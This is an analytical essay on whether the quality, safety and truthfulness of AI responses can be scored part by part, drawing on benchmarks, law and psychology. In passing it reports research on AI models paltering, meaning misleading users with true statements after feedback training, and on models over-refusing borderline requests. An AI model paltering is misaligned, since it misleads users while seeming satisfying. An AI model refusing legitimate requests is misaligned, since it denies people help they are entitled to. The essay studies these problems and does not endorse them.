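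No scores can put both mean memes' totals above a cutoff while keeping the other two memes' totals at or below it. This is impossible for the same reason that no weights could represent the reasons to panic about Keeling's bomb.

The skunk example is easier to represent as a sum. If only one of its four combinations is mean, we can give the skunk and the compliment one point each and call a combination mean if it scores two. But these points don't measure how hateful each part is alone, since neither is hateful.

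Separate scores helped little in the 2020 results. Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| Picture only, 2020 | 52.7% |
| Caption only, 2020 | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores, 2020 | 63.2% |
| Best model that processed both together, 2020 | 69.5% |
| Human annotators, 2020 | 84.7% |

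Averaging the picture and caption scores was only 0.4 points better than using the caption score alone. Models that combined the picture and caption earlier in their processing generally did better, but the best still scored 15 points below people.

Most of this gap has since closed. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, raising its accuracy from 63.4% to 83.5%. The first stage taught it background knowledge, such as the history behind a reference to the Holocaust, because the fact that makes a meme hateful may not appear in either the picture or the caption. A general-purpose model without special training can still struggle with similar material. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an accuracy of 78.8% on 354 images from HarMeme, another set of memes.

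### Safe pictures, safe questions and unsafe requests

A user's request can also be dangerous even when each part of it is harmless. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced a benchmark, SIUO, to test how models respond to such requests. In one example, a user sends a photograph looking down from a rooftop and asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. The photograph and the words are each unremarkable, but together they suggest that the user may be planning suicide. A cheerful reply that would suit someone planning a holiday could be terrible here.

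SIUO doesn't refute strict additivity, because it tests the parts of a request rather than those of a response. But a model that evaluates the picture and the words separately will misinterpret the request, and its reply can be harmful even if every sentence in it would be fine in most conversations.

SIUO contains 167 cases that people wrote and 102 that they made with help from a language model. For the second group, a model produced 1,019 questions from 2,000 pictures, and only 102 passed the checks. To confirm that the parts were safe, the researchers ran them through the filters of two commercial services, which passed about 95% and 96% of the entries. People then judged the replies of 15 models to the human-written cases. GPT-4V did best, replying safely 53.29% of the time, and the median for the other models was 23.65%.

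Newer models do better but still miss many cases. In *ReFrame*, Jiang, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score replies to SIUO from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 69.6 for safety and Gemini 3 Flash 76.5. We can't compare these scores directly with the earlier percentages because the scale is different. Adding a reminder to consider hidden risks in the picture and the text raised the scores to 84.3 and 83.7. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it.

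A model can fail such a test by misjudging one of the parts or by failing to combine them. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a benchmark of 8,187 picture-text pairs, in which people labelled each picture, text and pair separately. When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models classified the pair correctly about 90% of the time. When both parts were safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both parts correctly, so the mistake must have come from combining them. In the other 66%, it had misjudged at least one part.

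Other experiments confirm that pictures themselves cause some of the unsafe replies. *MSTS* (2025) rewrote 400 requests so that the text alone carried the whole meaning. One small model's unsafe replies fell from 7.3% to 2.5%, while GPT-4o was equally safe with both versions. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in the model it tested, which replied safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the danger but only 53.3% when the danger was in the picture. In 37% of the 200 failures the researchers examined, the model seemed to have overlooked the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail without recognizing what it implied, as when it identified a gun and went on to explain how to swap its parts.

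A good result can also be misleading. In one benchmark, the same question comes with either a safe or an unsafe photograph. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains while standing either above a rail yard or on the track. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) labelled 82.3% of the cases correctly with a rule that used only the image's size in pixels. The benchmark's creators had taken the safe photographs from one collection and the unsafe ones, which tended to be larger, from the web. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat this rule, with 88.4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2%. On 88 pairs of photographs that matched in size, the rule fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. The best of these models therefore seems to combine the photograph with the question.

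Barrios and Barrios also found that a model can rate a danger correctly without warning the user about it. Two small models rated the unsafe photograph as riskier in at least 92% of pairs. When the researchers asked the questions as a user would, one model's answers mentioned a risk in 55% of the unsafe cases and 45% of the safe ones. The other model's answers mentioned a risk in about a quarter of the unsafe cases and about a quarter of the safe ones.

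### Quoting abuse and naming poisons

Context can also make harmful words harmless. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to counterspeech, or speech that answers hate or misinformation. A reply denying that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy usually has to repeat the claim. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply, the longest shared phrase averaged 3.44 words.

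Gligorić and colleagues asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, and whether the text was itself hateful or misinformative. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, misclassified mention as use in 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It also wrongly labeled 8.9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformative. These wrong labels were more common when GPT-4 had misclassified a mention as a use (15.8% of replies) than when it had classified the mention correctly (4.5%).

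Palaskar and colleagues found a related problem in models newer than GPT-4. The models tended to misclassify acceptable pairs in which one part was unsafe, such as a disturbing picture with an educational question about a historical event. Making a model more lenient didn't solve this. Different instructions reduced Gemini 1.5's refusal rate from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests that deserved an answer, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe requests.

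Quoting something harmful or warning against it removes only some kinds of harm. Someone who quotes a lie to correct it isn't asserting it, and the correction can undo the damage the lie would do on its own. But instructions work just as well inside quotation marks. A detailed recipe for a rare poison would still be dangerous with "never do this" in front of it, because readers could still follow it. By contrast, "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas" protects people who are cleaning their bathrooms, though it would be dangerous advice without "never" and the explanation. The warning does tell a malicious reader that the mixture is toxic, but that fact is widely known and the benefit to everyone else is much greater.

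### Judging a book by its passages

Courts faced the problem of quotation long before language models existed. In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), an English court considered *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet that quoted books teaching priests how to question people about sexual sins. Henry Scott, a Protestant, sold it to expose what he considered the immorality of Catholic confession. About half of the pamphlet was not obscene, but the court allowed its destruction and held that Scott's good motive was no defense. The court's test was whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to such influences. Under this test, courts could condemn a book for isolated passages and their effect on the most susceptible readers.

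For decades, American courts used the Hicklin test, which let them find a book obscene because of isolated passages. They later moved to judging whole works. In 1933, John Woolsey, a federal judge in New York, read all of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and ruled that it was not obscene. An appeals court agreed the next year by two votes to one. Augustus Hand, writing for the majority, conceded that many long passages were obscene by any fair definition. But he found that these passages served to portray the characters' thoughts, and that the proper test was the book's dominant effect.

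The Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957), asking instead about the dominant theme of the material "taken as a whole". *Miller v. California* (1973) set out the current American test. A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Taken as a whole, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, as an average person would judge by the standards of the community.
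- It depicts sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
- Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Miller test for obscenity requires all three of its conditions to hold, rather than adding them up. A work with serious value is therefore not obscene, however offensive some of its scenes are. The second condition, patent offensiveness, doesn't include the words "taken as a whole", so an offensive passage still matters, but it can't make the work obscene on its own.

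If courts judge a work as a whole, publishers might try to protect an obscene book by adding respectable material. The Supreme Court observed in *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972) that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not protect an otherwise obscene publication. The added material has to change what the work does as a whole, as Joyce's portrayal of his characters did.

Judges must also decide what counts as the whole. England's Obscene Publications Act of 1959 requires courts to judge an article as a whole, unless it contains several distinct items, which they must judge separately. In 1971, the Court of Appeal applied this rule to the magazine *Oz*. It reasoned that a novelist may be unable to cut a passage without destroying the book's theme, while a magazine editor can leave out one item and print the rest. Courts should therefore judge a novel as a whole, but one obscene item is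 enough to condemn a magazine. Some long responses are more like magazines, so if a user asks five unrelated questions, four good answers don't make up for a dangerous one.

### Public facts and secret collections

Unlike obscenity law, which can excuse a work's worst parts if the whole is good, secrecy law can restrict a collection of information even when every item in it is public. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified government information if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For example, a catering invoice might give the number of meals delivered to a military base, and a shipping notice might give a date. Neither is secret, but together they could reveal the size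 and timing of a deployment.

This rule essentially tests for interaction, because the compilation has to reveal something that the individual items don't. A collection can also do harm without revealing anything new, by saving people work. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's summary of one man's criminal record. Many of the events in such summaries were already public in courthouse files around the country. The Supreme Court still allowed the government to withhold the summary to protect his privacy, because searching through scattered files is very different from reading a single page. A language model can do this kind of search in seconds, so a response that only collects public facts about someone may harm them.

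It is harder to say when the danger of a combination justifies suppressing it. In 1979, the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government argued that public information could become dangerous when someone collected and organized it. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

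In a 2005 article on what American lawyers call the mosaic theory, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that harmless pieces of information can combine into a harmful picture, but warned that officials had used the theory to make claims that nobody could disprove. An agency can say that almost any document might be the piece an enemy is missing, and a judge who doesn't know what the enemy already has can't easily check.

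## If every statement in an answer is true, is the answer truthful?

An answer can leave its reader with false beliefs even when every statement in it is true. Still, if we can judge any quality of an answer claim by claim, it ought to be truthfulness, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the sentences around it. For example, a date of birth and a ZIP code can be dangerous together, but both are still true.

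### Counting the supported facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known way of scoring truthfulness by claims. They asked language models to write biographies of 183 people. A model then split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each give one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score of a biography y is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

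f(y) = supported facts in y ÷ all facts in y

Min and colleagues scored individual facts instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's, and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%.

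Those models are now obsolete, but many checkers still begin by splitting a text into claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two successors from 2024. SAFE rewrites vague claims to make sense alone and discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, gives the checker the full report along with each sentence. These methods use context to interpret a claim, but they still judge each claim or sentence separately.

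FActScore also gives every fact equal weight. An answer with nine correct facts about a drug and one wrong dose that would be lethal scores 90%, and adding ten correct facts about the drug's history raises the score to 95%. Weighting the facts differently could fix this, but an answer that misleads its reader using only true statements would still score 100%.

### Two people with one name

A biography can describe a man who never existed even if each fact in it is true of somebody. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography of Dick Hanley, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death date is that of an American football coach with the same name. Wikipedia supports every fact, so the biography scores 100% when the facts are checked separately.

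To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and gave models search results that could cover more than one of them. They then changed the scoring. Facts that a reader would take to be about one person form a group, and a single person's Wikipedia page has to support the whole group. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

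| Model | FActScore | Score after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Grouping reverses the order of the last two models. Llama was good at copying sentences from the search results, while Tulu was better at telling people apart.

The new score still averages verdicts on single facts, but those verdicts can now depend on context. A checker has to read the whole paragraph to group the facts, and the verdict on Hanley's death date depends on which other facts are in his group.

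### True events in a misleading order

Suppose a user asks what has happened on Mill Street this year. Burglaries there doubled in the spring, the council hired two more police officers in June, and a homeless shelter opened in September. A model answers:

"A homeless shelter opened on Mill Street. Burglaries on the street doubled. The council hired two more police officers."

All three sentences are true, so the answer scores 3 out of 3. But many readers will conclude that the shelter caused the increase in burglaries, which had doubled months before it opened. If we move the first sentence to the end, the answer still scores 3 out of 3 but no longer suggests this.

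We can't fix the problem by choosing a different aggregation rule, because three scores have the same sum, mean and minimum in any order. A value function that allows for every interaction between parts would also fail, because both answers contain the same parts. We would have to count the order of the parts as another part.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie from misleading accounts of this kind. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, and the researchers shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, as if each event had happened after the last. The researchers made four such accounts from each summary, ranging from an easy one, with 80–90% of the pairs of events out of order, to an extremely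 hard one, with only 5–15%. Annotators checked 200 of the accounts and found that nearly all kept the events but changed the meaning.

Evaluators then scored the true and misleading accounts against the original book or script. The measure was how often a true account scored higher than a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as its checker, got 50.5%. GPT-4o mini got 64.2% when it scored each account as a whole, the best result of any existing evaluator.

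The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better when they read the whole account. But a better model wouldn't help FActScore distinguish the two accounts, because the events are all true and even a perfect checker would give both 100%.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events. Let α be the share of facts that are events rather than descriptions, E the share of events that are correct, D the share of descriptions that are correct, and O the share of pairs of correct events that are in the right order:

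score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

The Mill Street answer contains only events, and all of them are correct, but only one of the three pairs is in the right order. It scores 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, while the version with the shelter at the end scores 1. On MontageLie, DoveScore got 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only about a point better than GPT-4o mini did by giving the whole account a single score.

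DoveScore also gives harmless and harmful changes of order the same penalty. If a bakery had opened on Mill Street instead of a shelter, the answer would still score 1/3, though few readers would infer that the bakery caused the burglaries. We can't tell which changes matter without knowing what readers will infer.

### Paltering

Negotiators use true statements to mislead each other, a practice called paltering that Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied in *Artful Paltering* (2017). It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves someone uninformed.

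In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked if it had ever had problems. One group could either admit the problems or say there had never been any, and 55% chose the lie. The other group could either admit the problems or palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in bitter cold. In this group, 71% chose to palter, even though it gave them only a 60% chance of a sale and the lie gave the first group 80%.

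In another experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth most for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the students asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some falsely claimed they would build homes. Others paltered, with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

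| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated 1–7 after sellers learned the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

A fact-checker would flag only the lie, but the palter (a true statement meant to mislead) had almost the same effect on what sellers believed and what price they would accept.

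People who palter rate their own honesty higher than their targets do. In an online version of the negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues explain that palterers focus on whether their statements were true, while targets focus on the false impression they received.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors report that Gino helped collect data for the paper's survey of executives, but not for the experiments described here.

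Language models can palter too, whether or not they have intentions. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. They tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training on human feedback. Paltering rose by 57.8% after the training, and the damage it did to users' decisions nearly doubled. The size of the increase is uncertain because an AI judge identified the paltering, and people often disagreed with one another about what counted as paltering.

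After this training, more than 80% of the responses got the top rating for user satisfaction. So judging an answer as a whole is no protection if the judge doesn't know what the answer left out.

### No segment for a missing warning

"Ibuprofen works well for headaches" is true, so as a complete answer to the user on warfarin, it would score 100% on FActScore. Adding the warning about bleeding would not change the score. Scoring each sentence for harm could at least penalize the recommendation. But if the answer were "Rest and drink some water", no sentence would deserve a penalty, even though the user might still take ibuprofen.

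Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are correct, but not recall, the share of the facts it should include that it does include. A model can raise its score by saying less. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a measure that adds recall by assuming the user wants a certain amount of information. This discourages very short answers, but an answer can include many facts and still omit the most important one.

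Medical studies suggest that omissions are a large part of the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. To count them, the researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases and had specialists rate each one, so an AI system can lose points for never mentioning a necessary test. This method requires experts to work out what a good answer needs before anyone can score one.

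Even a judge who is looking for omissions can miss them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared two AI evaluations of medical answers. The more detailed one marked 551 answers as harmful for what they omitted, but the other found no such harm in 477 of them. Physicians who used the second evaluation's scoring guide agreed with that evaluation about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore blames the guide, which is lenient toward refusals that refer the user elsewhere.

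A true statement can also mislead when relevant information is missing. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open models statements that were true but didn't apply to the question. These statements often led the models to a wrong answer, sometimes even when the models had separately recognized that the statement didn't apply. Adding the relevant information almost eliminated the effect, much as the warning does in the warfarin answer.

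### Adding the implied claims to the list

A defender of scoring by claims can reply that the list of claims was incomplete. The Mill Street answer implies that the shelter opened before the burglaries increased and that it caused the increase. If we add these two false claims to the list, the answer scores 3 out of 5. Mentioning the shelter last removes both claims and restores the perfect score.

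We can write down "The shelter caused the burglaries" and check it against police records without first deciding how good the answer is. This differs from Brown's trick, which makes any total additive by working backward from the total to the values of the parts.

A lost connection between statements is easiest to restore when the original text states it. Chiang and Lee give the example "Because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, Tokyo has 14 million people", which becomes two true facts if the split drops "because". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the causes, time sequences and comparisons in a sentence before splitting it. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations that a claim has lost and adds what the claim presupposes. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated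 Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) compares the chain of events in a claim with the chain in the evidence.

The Mill Street answer is harder because no sentence in it states the false cause. The prompt in *Distill and Align* works on one sentence at a time and forbids adding details that aren't in the text. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt for deciding which sentences are complex enough to split, but all three sentences in the answer are simple.

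In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) propose a method for such cases, called claim expansion, but report no tests of it. A language model lists the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a statement, and a checker verifies each one. For example, most readers of "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" would infer that the fight came first, and many would infer that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading.

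Claim expansion would take a lot of computation for long answers. Ten sentences form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and some implications depend on three or more sentences. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may generate conclusions that no reader would draw, or that its choice of conclusions may show social bias. If the final score is an average, one false implication among twenty claims lowers it by only 5%, even if that implication is the main thing readers remember.

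Finding implied claims also takes knowledge that isn't in the text. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) analyzed the questions people would ask to check 100 claims. On average, each claim raised about one question that its wording alone didn't suggest, and most of these required background knowledge.

So someone has to read the whole answer before scoring its parts, but they can do that without judging it. A reader who knows nothing about Mill Street can see that the answer blames the shelter, and someone with the police records can then check whether the shelter is to blame. Each verdict is still about something definite, which is the main advantage of scoring by claims.

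This division of labor doesn't work for omissions. Noticing that the warfarin warning is missing requires knowing about the drug and what this user needs, which is most of what it takes to judge the answer. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, similarly found that models given only a claim and its context could often identify how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at explaining how it misled, particularly when this depended on missing information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which tested models on news previews, found that they often missed subtle omissions. Models that reasoned at more length caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

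## Do people judge a text by adding up its parts?

The shopping assistants in *Machine Bullshit* earned top satisfaction ratings for most of their answers, even though training had made those answers more misleading. A text's value can differ from how people judge it, and the two can depend on the text's parts in different ways. The value might be the sum of the parts while judges average them, or the parts might interact strongly in a way that judges miss. Preference data records only the judges' verdicts, so a reward model trained on it learns how people combine the parts of a response, including any mistakes they make.

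### Parallel lines

The psychologist Norman Anderson spent decades studying how people combine several pieces of information into one judgment. In *Information Integration Theory* (2016), he describes three rules that he thinks cover most cases: adding, averaging and multiplying.

To find out which rule people use, a researcher asks them to rate every combination of two factors. In one of Anderson's examples, children and college students rated how naughty a child was for throwing a rock at another child. The stories combined three intentions, from accident to malice, with four amounts of harm. We can plot the ratings with harm along the bottom and a separate line for each intention. Suppose a judge's private verdict is a + b, where a is the blame for the intention and b is the blame for the harm, and the rating is a straightforward rescaling of that verdict:

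rating = c₀ + c₁ × (a + b)

If we subtract the rating for an accident from the rating for malice at the same level of harm, b cancels out. The gap between the two lines is then the same at every level of harm, so the lines are parallel. Anderson found parallel lines at every age tested, from third grade to college.

Parallel lines are good evidence for an adding-type rule but not proof, because a distortion in the rating scale could cancel out an interaction in the judge's mind. Anderson tries to prevent this by giving people practice and showing them extreme examples to fix the ends of the scale.

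People also rated the likability of strangers described by pairs of adjectives. The raters usually feel that the adjectives change each other's meaning, so that "preoccupied" suggests something different in an earnest person than in an unproductive one. But the lines plotted from their ratings were parallel, even when they first wrote a paragraph describing the stranger. Anderson concludes that each adjective had a constant value and that people were wrong about how they made their judgments.

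This should caution anyone who argues from the feeling that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. But a list of adjectives is much simpler than an answer to a medical question, where one sentence can retract another. In the warfarin example, recommending ibuprofen makes the answer worse without the warning and slightly better with it, so an attentive judge's ratings shouldn't form parallel lines.

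Anderson also found that a long passage can contribute a single value to a judgment, as each biographical paragraph did when people rated the statesmanship of American presidents. This supports adding up paragraphs about different achievements, but not adding up the sentences inside them.

The order of the parts matters too. In a 1963 experiment, people who read a list of adjectives describing a person remembered the last ones best, but the first ones had the most influence on their opinion of the person. If readers treat sentences the same way, moving a sentence can change their judgment of a text without changing its content.

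### How averaging differs from adding

The average of two numbers is half their sum, so a judge who averages two equally important factors also produces parallel lines. To tell adding from averaging, we have to change the number of items. A mildly good item always raises the rating if the judge adds, but it can lower the rating of something very good if the judge averages.

Anderson's averaging rule gives each item a value s, for how good or bad it is, and a weight w, for how much it matters. It usually also includes an initial impression, s₀, which the judge has before learning anything:

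rating = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose the initial impression is neutral, with a value of 0 and a weight of 2. Each very good item is worth 40 and each mildly good one 10, and all of them have a weight of 1. The two rules then give these ratings:

| Items | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Two very good | 80 | 20 |
| Four very good | 160 | 26.7 |
| Two very good and two mildly good | 100 | 16.7 |

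Under either rule, four very good items rate higher than two. But under averaging, including two mildly good items with two very good ones lowers the rating from 20 to 16.7, even though each mild item would improve a neutral impression. Anderson found this pattern in a 1965 experiment, where including two moderately favorable adjectives in a description of a person with two highly favorable ones slightly lowered the person's rating.

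Averaging is less like addition when the weights are unequal. Anderson reports that negative information often gets more weight. Because a weighted average divides by the total weight, a heavily weighted item reduces the influence of everything else, so one alarming sentence can make a reader less responsive to the good sentences around it. The lines are then no longer parallel, and adding up fixed scores for each sentence can't reproduce the reader's ratings.

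### Twenty-four plates or forty pieces

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found that adding items to a set can lower how much people value it, even when some of them are useful. Students imagined shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces in good condition: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set therefore had seven more usable pieces, and the buyer could throw away the nine broken ones.

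Some students saw only one set and others saw both. They gave the most they would pay:

| | 24 pieces, none broken | 40 pieces, 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Averaging the quality of the pieces would produce the result in the first row, but Hsee explains it differently. People can't easily tell whether 31 usable pieces is a lot, but they can easily see that a set with broken pieces is defective. Those who see only one set rely on what is easy to judge, while those who see both can tell that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. Hsee suggests that people who already know what the goods are worth would be less likely to make the mistake.

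*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. Among people who saw only one dinnerware set, the smaller set was again valued more highly, by 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. But people who saw both sets preferred the larger one by only 0.09 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Comparing options side by side may therefore remove the mistake without reliably leading people to prefer the better option.

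This matters for preference data because annotators usually compare two responses, while users usually read only one. Hsee gives a similar example, in which a novelist asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic may notice real differences in quality and still choose the version that readers would enjoy less, because readers will see only one version and can't compare them. Comparison is better for finding out which response contains more of value, but separate ratings may be better for predicting whether a user will be satisfied, though users can be satisfied with a response that misleads them.

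### The cost of adding something small

People who put together a package often don't expect others to judge it by the average of its parts. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, found that presenters spent more money to make a bundle of products look more expensive, although the addition made it seem cheaper to the people evaluating it. In one test, described in Scientific American's *Perceived Gift Values Get Averaged, Not Added*, people shown an iPod with a free music download valued the gift less than people shown only the iPod. Someone who finishes a good answer with three minor tips may be making the same mistake.

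In some cases, we can be sure that people's evaluations are wrong. Spiller and Ariely (2021), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on …*, studied things, such as money, that people can exchange for something else. The value of such a thing depends on the best use for it, so the right aggregation rule is the maximum, and adding another possible use can't lower the value. But in two experiments with 2,205 people in total, adding less attractive uses lowered the perceived value, as if people were partly averaging the uses.

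People may have a better reason not to add up the parts when the parts are arguments. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) offer another explanation of why a weak argument in favor of something can make people less convinced of it. A listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade them may assume that the speaker chose the best argument available. If that argument is weak, the listener can infer that the case is poor.

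An invented example shows that this can be sound reasoning. Suppose half of job applicants are strong, and 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones are punctual. Learning that an applicant is punctual should then raise the odds that they are strong from even to 3 to 2. Now suppose we learn this from a referee who mentions punctuality only when the applicant has no outstanding work to praise. If 80% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones have outstanding work, a strong applicant gets the letter about punctuality 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time and a weak one 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. The letter therefore makes the odds 3 to 1 against the applicant being strong, even though the fact in it is true and favorable.

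Barnett and colleagues' explanation fits faint praise better than broken saucers, since nobody includes broken saucers to persuade a buyer. It also assumes that the speaker has chosen the strongest points. A reader who thinks a model lists everything relevant has no reason to find the strong points less convincing because a weak one appears beside them. So when an annotator marks a response down for a weak argument, we can't tell from the verdict alone whether the annotator averaged the strength of the arguments or drew a reasonable conclusion about what was missing.

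### Adding up errors in translations

Translation has the longest record of people scoring text by its parts. The best-known system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), asks an annotator to mark each error in a translation, name its type, such as omission or wrong grammar, and say how serious it is. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used these penalties:

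| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Text so garbled that it is not a translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, so lower is better. A segment with a reversed negation and two awkward phrases gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and five awkward phrases count as much as one reversed negation.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply the scheme to the output of leading 2020 systems that translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Their ratings produced a quite different ranking of the systems than less expert raters' overall scores had, and clearly placed human translations above machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the less expert raters did. The professionals' expertise probably accounts for part of the improvement, although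 the scheme looks very successful.

The annotators could also see the whole document while they marked each segment, so they could treat an ambiguous word as harmless if the next sentence made it clear, or as a major error if it contradicted an earlier paragraph. The total is therefore a sum of judgments that already take context into account.

The formula itself still doesn't account for interactions between errors. If a translator gets a company's name wrong in the same way in ten sentences, a plain sum counts ten errors, though the reader has only one thing to correct. MQM also measures only faults, so a flat translation and a beautiful one both score 0 if neither contains an error.

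### Good sentences in a worse document

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their evidence came from ratings of single sentences. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as entire documents:

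| What raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, the difference between machine and human translations was not statistically significant. Raters who saw whole documents clearly preferred the human translations. One article described a WeChat service for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator used the same name for the service throughout, while the machine used several. Each name might seem fine in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article could think they referred to different services.

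Adding up scores for isolated sentences can't reveal this problem, however careful the scoring. But a verdict on a document can still be a sum if the parts include relations between sentences. An MQM annotator who reads the document can mark the changing name as an inconsistency and add a penalty for it, much as a fact-checker can add an implied claim to the list.

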